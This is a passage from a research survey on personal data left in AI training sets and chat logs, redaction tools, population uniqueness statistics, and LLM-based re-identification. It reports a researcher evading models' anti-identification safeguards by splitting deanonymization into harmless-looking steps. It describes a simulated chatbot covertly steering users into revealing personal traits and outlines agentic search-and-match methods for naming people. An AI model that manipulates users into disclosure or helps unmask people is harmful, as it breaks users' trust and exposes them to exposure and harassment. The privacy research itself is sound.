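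Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the list, 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They extracted the text inside the images with recognition software, ran Presidio over that text and the captions, and searched both for keywords. Presidio reported names in 1.3 million captions, but many of its detections were false, so they used it only to decide where to look and counted only what they had inspected themselves.

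They found credit cards with names and security codes, passports, driver's licences, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's. They also found 142 entries that linked a person's full name to a religion, an ethnicity or a sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, and in 20 of those SCRFD had marked no face to blur. Blurring would not have helped much in the other 119, since the name was in the text. Location data was another gap, because cameras can store coordinates in image files and the download program extracted this information for every image. In a subsample of the files that had a location field, 28.6% held a precise latitude and longitude.

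Hong and colleagues made two estimates for the whole dataset. The first concerns resumes. Keywords led to 3,634 images, of which 805 showed a legible resume that was not obviously fake. For 168 of them, they found a public profile or news item with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the estimate is

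$$168 \times 1{,}000 = 168{,}000,$$

with a confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. Hong and colleagues state the lower end, "at least 136,000". Many of these resumes gave home or email addresses, and some gave the details of other people, such as referees or the applicant's children.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for resumes without the keywords, resumes in other languages, or the 637 legible resumes whose owners Hong and colleagues could not match to a profile. If all 805 resumes belonged to real people, the estimate would be about 805,000. The original estimate is therefore a sound minimum, but the total could be much higher.

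The second estimate tests the filter itself. Hong and colleagues ran a commercial face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. They looked at each one, and 854 showed a real human face. The rest were drawings or mistakes. Scaled up, this gives

$$\frac{854}{100{,}000} \times 12.8 \text{ billion} \approx 109 \text{ million}$$

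images with faces that the filter misses completely, and an interval of 100 to 119 million. CommonPool's makers had measured SCRFD's recall at 90.5% before they released the data. Most of the missed faces are small and hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images also came with a name.

### What people tell chatbots

WildChat is the most studied public chat dataset. Its makers gave free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published, and ran Presidio on the text before release. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) checked for remaining personal data by running a different detector, Microsoft's commercial Azure service, on 5,000 of the English conversations, one per IP address.

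Azure flagged PII in more than 70% of the queries. That figure overstates the exposure, because most of the finds were names of people and organisations. WildChat users often ask for stories, in which the names may be invented, and no detector can tell whether a name in a story belongs to someone the user knows. The email addresses, street addresses and IP addresses were rarer but more worrying. When Mireshghallah and colleagues looked at them, almost all were correctly identified, and many belonged to real people. Personal data also turned up where users may not have thought about it, for example in 48% of translation requests, since people paste in whole letters.

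The detector's labels were unreliable even when it found sensitive data. Azure marked some strings as international bank account numbers, but none were. Most were keys and tokens for online services, which should be removed anyway. Mireshghallah and colleagues dropped the passport category because it produced so many errors, although it did catch one real passport number.

GPT-4 then labeled the queries for sensitive topics, and almost 15% mentioned one that isn't PII in the usual sense. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a drink for very small doses. Azure flagged nothing in that message because it contains no name, number or address. Other users described sexual preferences through the stories they requested, or pasted private messages about work and money.

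Newer studies use complete ChatGPT histories that people donated for research. These histories come closer to ordinary use than WildChat, which may have attracted people who wanted to hide requests from OpenAI, but they are not public. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information and sorted those into 20 categories.

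| Kind of disclosure | Share of flagged messages |
|---|---|
| Personal identifiers, account credentials | 3.9% |
| Location, age | 12.4% |
| Religion, ethnicity and citizenship, political views | 6.9% |
| Job and education | 25.1% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% |
| Money, family, health and all other categories | 21.4% |

Common detectors have entity types for at least some of the data in the first three rows, such as card numbers, place names and nationalities. Those rows add up to about 23%. The other 77% are in categories that a typical detector has no type for, though it may catch an employer's name in a message about work. The classifier gave each message a single category, so a message about a job that includes a phone number counts only under jobs, and the share of messages with identifiers is probably higher than the table suggests.

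Two other studies had broadly similar results. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual turns, most often about places, family and friends, health, business projects, and feelings. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found personal health information in about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Users often added their age, gender and occupation to get better advice, which put quasi-identifiers next to the most sensitive fact in the message.

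Public releases add data that makes these details easier to combine. The current version of WildChat includes each user's country, state and hashed IP address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses these fields to link conversations that may come from the same person. After cleaning, its dataset has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. The links are imperfect, and the paper presents its results on individual users cautiously, but the hash works like the consistent pseudonyms that Lukas and colleagues warned about.

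Some dataset makers have done more than run a filter once. WildChat's creators took steps to remove further sensitive data after Mireshghallah and colleagues contacted them, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), though copies downloaded earlier still contain the old text. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users had shared through public links, redacted them with Presidio, and had a language model check the result.

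Human review is stricter but works only for small collections. For *SENSE-7* (2025), a language model edited 695 conversations, many about mental health and work, and two authors then read each one. They dropped 23 that they could not anonymise without destroying the context. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), the researchers considered publishing their participants' chats but found it very hard to remove every identifying detail. They give the invented example of someone who mentions finishing a PhD in a given year and then starting work at a particular institution.

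### Auditing with a detector

Nearly all these auditors used a detector or a classifier to decide what to look at. They then checked its finds by hand, which measures precision. They rarely checked the text it had passed over, which would measure recall. The true number of identifiers in a corpus depends on both:

$$\text{true count} = \frac{\text{matches} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

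Subramani and colleagues found 16.4 million email matches in the Pile and estimated from hand checks that 12.6 million were real. The true number would be 14 million if their pattern catches 90% of email addresses and 21 million if it catches 60%. They did not measure recall because that would take a large team of readers, each of whom would see personal data that the study was meant to protect. Matches are also rare. In Dolma, about one web page in 5,000 contained a match, so a person reading pages at random would get through thousands before finding an example.

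A second detector helps, as Rekognition did with SCRFD, but anything that both tools miss is still not counted. Language models extend the search to topics without a fixed format, but researchers again check only the results that the model flags. Mireshghallah and colleagues read 20 positive results for each sensitive topic, and Zaman and Garimella hand-coded 200 flagged messages. Language models can also overcount. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), which extracts disclosures from WildChat and another public chat dataset, had to tell its model to accept only statements about the user because many conversations describe fictional people.

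Small samples also make estimates uncertain. *What's In My Big Data?* estimated the number of real identifiers in several corpora by checking a sample of matches and extrapolating. It checked 17 email matches from one image dataset. If nine of the 17 are real, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, and the estimate for the whole corpus is equally uncertain. For S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, it checked ten email matches. Langlais and colleagues later cited *What's In My Big Data?* as evidence that S2ORC contains large quantities of email addresses.

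Showing that a corpus contains personal data takes much less evidence than estimating how much it contains. Hong and colleagues base their legal argument mainly on the presence of such data, which a single confirmed passport can establish.

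## Population statistics and simulated re-identification

The quasi-identifiers left in a redacted message can together identify one person. Privacy researchers measure that risk by counting how many people share all of them.

*K-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines the usual measure of re-identification risk. A published table has k-anonymity if each person's record is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others in the table. With k = 5, every combination of age, sex and ZIP code in the table belongs to at least five people. A single chat message has no other records around it, so researchers compare it with a population instead, and k becomes the expected number of people who match everything the message reveals.

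### Narrowing a population

The simplest estimate multiplies the size of the population, N, by the share of people who have each trait:

$$k = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots$$

After redaction, Dana Whitlow's message still describes "a 41-year-old nurse in the river town where the paper mill closed last spring". Suppose that the town has 30,000 people and that the reader takes the writer to be a woman. Half the residents are female, about one in 80 was born in any given year, and perhaps one in 50 is a nurse:

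$$30{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{80} \times \frac{1}{50} \approx 4.$$

Most of the narrowing comes from the mention of the paper mill. It reduces the population to consider from about 340 million, the whole United States, to 30,000, a factor of more than 11,000. Without it, the same sex, age and job would fit some 42,500 women nationwide.

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das et al., 2025) explains that k = 1 describes the risk from someone who already knows a person with those traits, such as a friend. A stranger may not be able to name the writer even when k is small, because public databases seldom list people's jobs, ages and life events together, although an attacker with web search may be able to assemble them. Whitlow's colleagues and neighbours are the people most likely to make the connection, and also the most likely to care about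 the medical leave.

### Traits that go together

The multiplication is exact only if the traits are independent, and the nurse's are not. Roughly nine in ten American nurses are women, so learning the writer's sex rules out few nurses. Nurses are also all of working age, so 41-year-olds make up a larger share of them than of a population that includes children and pensioners. The town would have about 600 nurses. If 90% are women and their ages are spread evenly over 45 working years, the estimate is

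$$600 \times 0.9 \times \frac{1}{45} = 12,$$

three times the first answer.

Assuming independence can also produce an estimate that is too high. An example table in Sweeney (2000), *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, lists twelve patients, of whom six are white and five are women. Multiplying the shares predicts 2.5 white women, but the table has only one. Sweeney also describes a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community in 1990 and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. A young adult's age would be almost as revealing there as a name, but a calculation based on national age shares would overestimate the number of young adults.

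The high estimate is the worse of the two errors for a person deciding whether to send a message, because it makes a risky text look safe. Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce both errors with a method called BRANCH. A language model identifies the traits in a text, orders them, and decides which earlier traits affect each later one. It then estimates how common each trait is among people with those earlier traits, such as the share of mothers among a town's technology workers, and multiplies the shares.

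To test BRANCH, annotators used public statistics to work out k, the number of people who fit a text, by hand for Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the annotators' figure for 73% of the texts, compared with 59% when the same model reasoned step by step without BRANCH's structure. About a quarter of the step-by-step errors came from ignoring a link between traits. In one, the model assumed that 10% of people have social anxiety, although the writer was autistic and the rate among autistic people is about 50%. Step-by-step estimates were far too high for 28% of texts, compared with 12% for BRANCH. The worst estimate was 2.5 million people for a text that fit only one.

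*Beyond Direct Identifiers* uses a simplified version of BRANCH to score rewritten chatbot queries. It notes that the remaining independence assumption often makes k too low, which errs on the side of caution by overstating re-identification risk. The larger weakness is that a language model supplies the population shares from memory, and nobody has checked them against real population statistics.

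### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

In the best-known estimate of uniqueness, Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) were likely to be the only person with their combination of ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The figure was 53% with city or town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Hospital datasets without names often included ZIP code, sex and date of birth, as did voter lists with names.

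Sweeney's counting rule probably made the 87% too high. For each ZIP code and age group, Sweeney compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations, so if a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique. But many residents share a combination well before the population reaches that limit. If 4,000 residents have random birth dates, only about 40% of them have a combination to themselves, but the rule counts all 4,000 as likely to be unique.

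Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for these coincidences. The census gives the number of people of each sex and year of age in every ZIP code, and Golle spread their birthdays evenly over 365 days. If n people share a ZIP code, sex and birth year, the expected number with a birthday to themselves is

$$n \left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}.$$

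For Americans under 50, the median group has about 200 people. The formula gives 116 people with a unique birthday, or 58%. Over the whole population in 2000, Golle found the following shares of unique people:

| Known besides sex | ZIP code | County |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Golle obtained 61% for the 1990 census, so ten years of population change does not explain the difference from Sweeney's 87%. Golle could not explain the difference but suspected that the 1990 data by ZIP code was too coarse. The counting rule is another likely cause.

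The table shows how much removing the day and month of birth reduces the risk of re-identification, even if the year remains. Leaving the year may still be unsafe in a longer text. For example, a typical group of 200 people with the same ZIP code, sex and birth year shrinks to four if the text also gives a job that one person in 50 has.

People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. County, sex and full birth date are enough to place 43.6% of Americans in a group of five or fewer. Re-identification risk rises quickly after age 50 and is lowest around 20, because students crowd into university towns. A 19-year-old woman in one Texas college ZIP code shared her sex, age and ZIP code with 3,744 others.

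### Matches in an incomplete list

Sweeney and Golle worked with a census of everyone, but an attacker usually has a partial list, such as one hospital's patients or one company's customers. Defenders of anonymised data have argued that this protects people, because a record that matches someone's details might belong to another person with the same details, while the person being sought is not in the list.

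Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculate how likely such a match is to be right. They fit a statistical model, a Gaussian copula, to the partial data. It estimates how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes goes together, so it does not treat the attributes as independent. From the model they calculate p, the chance that a random person has the full combination of details. In a population of n people, the chance that a match is correct is then

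$$\kappa = \frac{1 - (1-p)^n}{np}.$$

Rocher and colleagues call κ the correctness, meaning the chance that a match is the right person. If exactly two other people share the details, that chance is one in three, and the formula averages over the possible numbers of such people. For the nurse, the independent estimate of about four women gives a κ of 26%, and the estimate of 12 gives about 8%.

Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data. When they fitted it to a 1% sample, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. When the model put the chance that someone was unique above 95%, it was wrong about 6.7% of the time. They also applied it to a well-known match from the 1990s between a public figure and a hospital record without a name. Based on ZIP code, birth date and sex, the match had a 77%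 chance of being correct. Adding the person's number of children would have raised that to 99.8%.

Their most quoted figure is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people unique. The abstract applies it to Americans, but the calculation covers Massachusetts. Population size strongly affects any such figure. A follow-up by Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, addresses this with a two-parameter model that forecasts how the share of people a technique correctly identifies changes between a small experiment and the real world.

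### How RAT-Bench simulates an attack

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, February 2026) used the 2019 method to test redaction tools. Because the benchmark includes population data, it can give a missed date of birth more weight than a missed marital status.

Krčo and colleagues started with anonymous individual records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They used nine quasi-identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each profile, they picked five of the nine at random and looked for a record that those five would identify with more than 90% correctness.

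They then invented six direct identifiers to fit the record. The first name is one given to American babies of the sex and birth year in the record, and the card number passes the Luhn check. The address belongs to a restaurant, so that no real home appears in the data. Each text includes one of the six identifiers.

GPT-4.1 wrote a medical consultation, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript around each profile. Krčo and colleagues made 100 texts at each of three levels of difficulty:

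- **Easy:** the speaker states the details in standard form, such as "I am divorced."
- **Hard:** the details are still explicit but in an unusual form. A speaker might say "I'm not married any more", spell out a name letter by letter, or break up a phone number with "euhm".
- **Implied:** the text only hints at the details, for example by mentioning a local train service instead of the state. These texts contain no direct identifiers.

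After a tool redacts a text, GPT-4.1 acts as the attacker and guesses the personal details from what is left. If it recovers a direct identifier, Krčo and colleagues count the person as re-identified. Otherwise they calculate κ for the whole US population from the quasi-identifiers the model guessed correctly. The attack succeeds if κ is above one in five. This corresponds to k = 5, a value some official guidance recommends for published data.

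The attacker never searches for anyone, and the names in the profiles are invented. An attack succeeds if the recovered details would be enough to single out the person in a complete list of Americans.

### Results in English

Krčo and colleagues tested 12 set-ups. Six are NER-based tools, often with added rules, and one, TEM, randomly swaps words for similar ones. The other five use a language model instructed to remove personal data. Two of the instructions are Anthropic's "PII purifier", a short general prompt, and Rescriber, which lists the types of data to look for. The table gives the share of people the attacker re-identified.

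| Redaction | Easy | Hard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GliNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| TEM | 91% | 85% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
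| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Average of the 12 | 44% | 69% | 28% |

With 100 texts per level, a figure such as 41% has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between tools mean little. On implied details, Presidio and no redaction differ by two people in 100. UniNER's 37% is higher than the 32% for unredacted text, probably by chance.

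Presidio's 41% on easy texts comes mostly from quasi-identifiers. Most tools found the direct identifier when the speaker gave it in standard form, so the attacker worked from the date of birth, the state or the job. The tools often hid dates of birth and sometimes states and races. For other quasi-identifiers, they rarely prevented a correct guess in more than 20% of cases.

On hard texts, direct identifiers account for most of the successes against the NER-based tools. The success rate against Presidio nearly doubled to 77%, because its patterns do not match a phone number split into pieces or an email address with "at" and "dot" written out. Tools also failed on easy texts in ways unrelated to format. GliNER removed a name from the user's message but left it in the chatbot's reply. Presidio replaced the city in one address but kept the street, house number and ZIP code.

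Azure had the lowest rates on easy and hard texts, partly because it deleted a lot of text that identified nobody, including "patient" and "one". Krčo and colleagues used BLEU to measure how much of the original wording survived, and Azure scored low. GPT-4.1 with the Anthropic prompt kept much more of the text and came second on easy texts, but it takes far more computing.

The rates also rise with the number of details in the text. In a separate test, Krčo and colleagues put one, three or five direct identifiers in easy texts and left out the quasi-identifiers. TEM missed a single identifier in 33% of texts. If misses were independent, five identifiers would expose $1 - 0.67^5 \approx 86\%$ of people, but the measured figure was 94%. With nine quasi-identifiers and no direct identifiers, the attacker re-identified 60% of people after Presidio processed the text.

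### Spanish and Chinese

Krčo and colleagues also generated 50 easy texts each in Spanish and Simplified Chinese from a subset of the same profiles and ran three tools on them.

| Redaction | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presidio | 48% | 88% | 86% |
| Azure | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic prompt | 24% | 26% | 24% |

Krčo and colleagues followed Microsoft's instructions and gave Presidio the spaCy model for each language. It still left almost nine in ten people exposed, which they attributed to weaker NER models outside English. The profiles describe Americans in every language, so the test varies the language but not the names or number formats. A company in Madrid might get better results because of Presidio's Spanish recognizers, or worse results because of Spanish addresses.

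### Telling the tool what to hide

Better instructions can help a language model redact details it would otherwise miss. On 50 of the English texts, GPT-4.1 with the plain Anthropic prompt left 30% of people exposed at the easy level and 56% at the hard level. When Krčo and colleagues listed all 15 identifiers in the prompt, the rates fell to 14% and 42%. Listing only the six direct identifiers did not help, with rates of 40% and 54%. The full list made almost no difference on implied details (16% against 18%).

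An iterative anonymizer revises text repeatedly to keep an attacker model from guessing correctly, as does the rewriting method that Oh and colleagues tested. Krčo and colleagues gave the anonymizer four lists of attributes to protect.

| List given to the anonymizer | Easy | Hard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact 15 identifiers | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The 15 plus ten other census attributes | 8% | 18% | 10% |
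| Five of the 15, picked at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's own list of types | 56% | 84% | 26% |

With the right list, this was the strongest redaction in the benchmark that kept the conversation, but with Presidio's list it did no better than Presidio itself, at a much higher cost. The ten extra attributes did little harm, so a list that is too long is much safer than one that is too short. Even the longest of these lists would leave out a detail like the closed paper mill.

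Only replacing the conversation with a short summary came close to removing the risk. Using Clio, a prompt from Anthropic, a model writes a summary of at most two sentences without names, places or other proper nouns. The attacker re-identified 4% of people from the summaries of easy and hard texts and 1% from those of implied texts. Such summaries may be enough for counting what users ask about, but not for answering a patient's question or training a model on whole conversations.

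### Chosen profiles and text written to order

The percentages describe people whom Krčo and colleagues chose because they are easy to single out. Every profile was more than 90% identifiable from its five quasi-identifiers before any redaction. Among ordinary users, whose details often fit thousands of others, a smaller share would be identifiable after redaction with the same tools. The 41% for Presidio can be used to compare it with other tools on difficult cases, but not to estimate how many of a company's customers a reader could identify.

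The text is also synthetic and denser in personal details than most real messages. GPT-4.1 had instructions to reveal every chosen detail and, at the hard level, to phrase the details so that standard tools might miss them. Some people do speak and type that way, especially in transcripts, but RAT-Bench does not estimate how often.

The benchmark can also understate the risk, because it compares each person with the whole US population and its only location quasi-identifier is the state. In a state of six million people, simple multiplication gives about 750 women who match the nurse's sex, age and job. RAT-Bench would count the message as safe, but a neighbour who knows the town has between four and 12 candidates.

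All the results come from one attacker model, GPT-4.1. Krčo and colleagues tried newer GPT models, but models such as GPT-5 often refused to guess personal attributes. A model that does not refuse and reasons better would probably recover more, especially from implied details, where GPT-4.1 fell short in two thirds of the untouched texts. The one-in-five threshold matters less, since changing it moved the rates at extreme settings but hardly altered the ranking of the tools.

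### The same test in Malaysia

In November 2026, Chew, Yao and colleagues repeated the benchmark with Malaysian data and a different attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*). They built profiles from a synthetic version of Malaysian census records and added local identifiers, such as pension fund and tax numbers. They then generated texts in Malaysian English and in Malay.

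| Redaction | English, easy | English, hard | Malay, easy | Malay, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% | 100% | 96% |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 52% | 28% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 42% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic prompt | 21% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Rescriber prompt | 21% | 31% | 8% | 37% |

Language models again did best overall, so the main pattern does not depend on American profiles or on GPT-4.1 as the attacker. The individual figures are harder to compare with the originals because the country, the identifiers, the writing model and the attacker all changed at once. Presidio's apparent improvement on hard Malay texts, at 28%, came from deleting most of the text. Its average BLEU score in Malay was 0.17, against 0.92 for Haiku with the Anthropic prompt.

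The results differed most for the implied texts. In the first batch of Malaysian English texts, the attacker re-identified only 5% of people even without redaction, because the clues were too weak. Chew and colleagues rewrote 61 of the 100 texts by hand to strengthen the clues, which raised the rate to 35%. Presidio then cut it to 2%, although it had made almost no difference on the American texts, possibly because the stronger clues relied more on named places and institutions, which Presidio removes. The measured risk from implied details depends heavily on how the clues are written, and real users' clues may resemble neither set.

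## Re-identification attempts on redacted text

In RAT-Bench, the attacker model did not look anyone up. Other researchers have given language models text about real people, often along with a web search tool, and counted how many of those people the models could name or describe. Most of them were easier to find than an average chatbot user would be.

### Inferring traits from comments

Attribute inference means working out a personal detail that a text implies but does not state. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough test of how well general-purpose language models do this. The researchers took the public comments of 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling eight traits by hand: age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, income and relationship status. They then tested nine models on the comments. GPT-4 did best, with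 its first guess matching the label 85.5% of the time and one of its top three guesses matching 95.2% of the time. They estimated that GPT-4 cost 1/100 as much as the human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

In one example, invented to resemble real comments, a commuter describes getting stuck waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The comment contains no place name for a redaction tool to find.

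Staab and colleagues then used Microsoft Azure's language service to mask every location, address, person, organisation, event, date, age, number and currency that it detected in the comments with a score above 0.4. This removes more than a typical PII filter does. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Masking reduced accuracy most where the comments stated a trait openly. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the labels that human readers had found easiest, but only from 78% to 64% on those of medium difficulty. It fell from 69% to 62% on the hardest labels, but there were only 13 of these, so the difference is one correct answer.

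The labels record what human readers concluded, and no Reddit user confirmed them, so 85.5% measures agreement with careful readers. Sex has two possible values here, and most of the forum's users are male, so a program that always answered "male" would usually be right. GPT-4's 98% on sex is therefore less impressive than its 86% on location, where the model had to name a place without a list of options.

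The same paper simulated a chatbot that secretly steers the conversation towards the user's age, sex and where they live. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and 20 users instructed not to reveal these details, and the chatbot inferred 59% of the details correctly. Staab and colleagues did not try to name anyone, but they noted that inferred traits could be checked against public records to find the person. Later researchers did this with models that search the web.

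### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work: 1,000 with a general group of workers, 125 with creative professionals and 125 with scientists. Its model Claude conducted them through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer, which Anthropic says adjusts its follow-up questions to each participant's answers.

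Anthropic partly redacted the transcripts before releasing them. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the scientists' interviews no longer contained names, advisors or publication titles, but still described methods, working routines and each person's role. Claude had opened the interviews by asking the scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. An unusual method combined with an unusual finding can identify a paper almost as clearly as its title.

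Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this within a day of the release. A language model picked out the 24 scientist interviews that mentioned published work. A second model, with web search, looked for publications that fitted each interview and rated its confidence in the matches. It gave its highest rating to matches for seven interviews, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the papers. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the models had safeguards against identifying people, but Li got around them by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks.

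Finding the paper does not always identify the speaker, because a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. A thesis has only one author, and some of the six matches were theses or dissertations. Even narrowing the speaker down to a few co-authors can do harm, because some participants had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own skills or described uses of AI that an employer or a journal might not allow.

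Li reported the results to Anthropic and suggested taking the dataset down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workers promised that their answers would not be "personally attributed to you", which a participant could easily take as a promise of anonymity. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description and, as of January 8, 2026, had done nothing further.

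In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), Li says people share details gradually as an AI asks questions and may not realise how much they have revealed. In several of the matched interviews, the follow-up questions drew out the details that made the project recognisable. Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses from interviews since March 23, 2026, consistent with the choices participants make during the session.

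Three other groups have tried to identify people from the same transcripts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 33 scientists who had discussed past research and gave them to an agent, a model that plans and runs its own searches. They did not try to avoid refusals by splitting the task into steps. The agent named 11 of the scientists, and Lermen and colleagues accepted nine of those identifications. It refused or gave no name for the other 22. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews.

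| Study | Interviews attempted | Accepted matches |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues | the scientists' interviews | 6 |
| Wen and Li | all 1,250 interviews | 43 |

The re-identification rate depends on which interviews the denominator includes. The six interviews Li re-identified are 25% of the 24 that mentioned a publication but only 5% of all the interviews with scientists. The counts can't be added together, because the researchers keep the identities secret and the same people may appear in several lists.

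On Wen and Li's first pass, the model gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but 63 of these answers were wrong. In 60 it had found Anthropic's own dataset online, and in three it had found a business. For the 61 people it named, Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but it doesn't remove a wrong name that the model gives every time. Only participants, or Anthropic if it kept their names, could confirm the matches.

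Scientists were the easiest to match, and only three of the 125 creative professionals were among the 43. Unlike most jobs, research leaves a searchable public record of who did what.

### Matching accounts at scale

To measure the success rate reliably, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found such people on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where some users link to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, web addresses and usernames from 338 users' profiles but kept employers, universities and interests. An agent then searched the web for each person and named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. In two smaller tests with Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%.

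Because an agent on the open web depends on an opaque search engine, Lermen and colleagues also built a method that matches one set of profiles against another. A language model first summarises each person's posts. The software converts the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar, and retrieves the nearest candidates. A language model then picks the best candidate or none and scores its confidence, so that the attacker can discard doubtful matches.

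They compared this with an older attack by Narayanan and Shmatikov, which matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews by giving more weight to rarely rated films. The table shows recall at 99% precision, meaning one match in 100 is wrong.

| Task | Candidates | Older attack | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
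| Match a Reddit user's posts in two sets of film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

At 90% precision, the new method reached a recall of up to 68%, while the older method's recall stayed near zero. In the LinkedIn test, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Most of the gain at high precision came from having a model reason about the shortlist. With embeddings alone, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%.

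The film test had low recall because the profiles contained only film reviews, and almost half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. A long chat history gives a reader more to match than a single message, even if no message in it looks revealing.

These users had not tried to hide. People who link to their LinkedIn profile probably also write more openly about their work than people who want to stay anonymous, so Lermen and colleagues expect their measured recall to be too high. In the Reddit tests, both halves of each pair came from one account, so their writing and interests were more alike than those of two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

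Every target in the main tests also had a matching account among the candidates, which an attacker cannot assume. If a share $\pi$ of targets have a match, the attacker's precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $r$ is the recall, $w$ is the share of matchable targets for which the attacker picks a wrong account, and $f$ is the share of the other targets for which it picks any account at all. Suppose that $r$ is 50% and that $w$ and $f$ are both 5%. If every target has a match, precision is 91%. If one in ten has a match it is 50%, and if one in 100 does it is 9%, so ten of every 11 accusations would fall on the wrong person.

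Lermen and colleagues report that a language model attack reached about 9% recall at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. That result requires a false-match rate $f$ below about one in a million, but they tested the attack on only 5,000 targets without a match, so it must have made no false matches among them. If the true rate were 0.01%, a test of 5,000 would still show no errors about 60% of the time, and precision would be only about 8%. The test shows that the attack rarely matches a target to the wrong person, but it is too small to support a precision claim when only one target in 10,000 has a match.

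### AgentDoxx and its invented interviews

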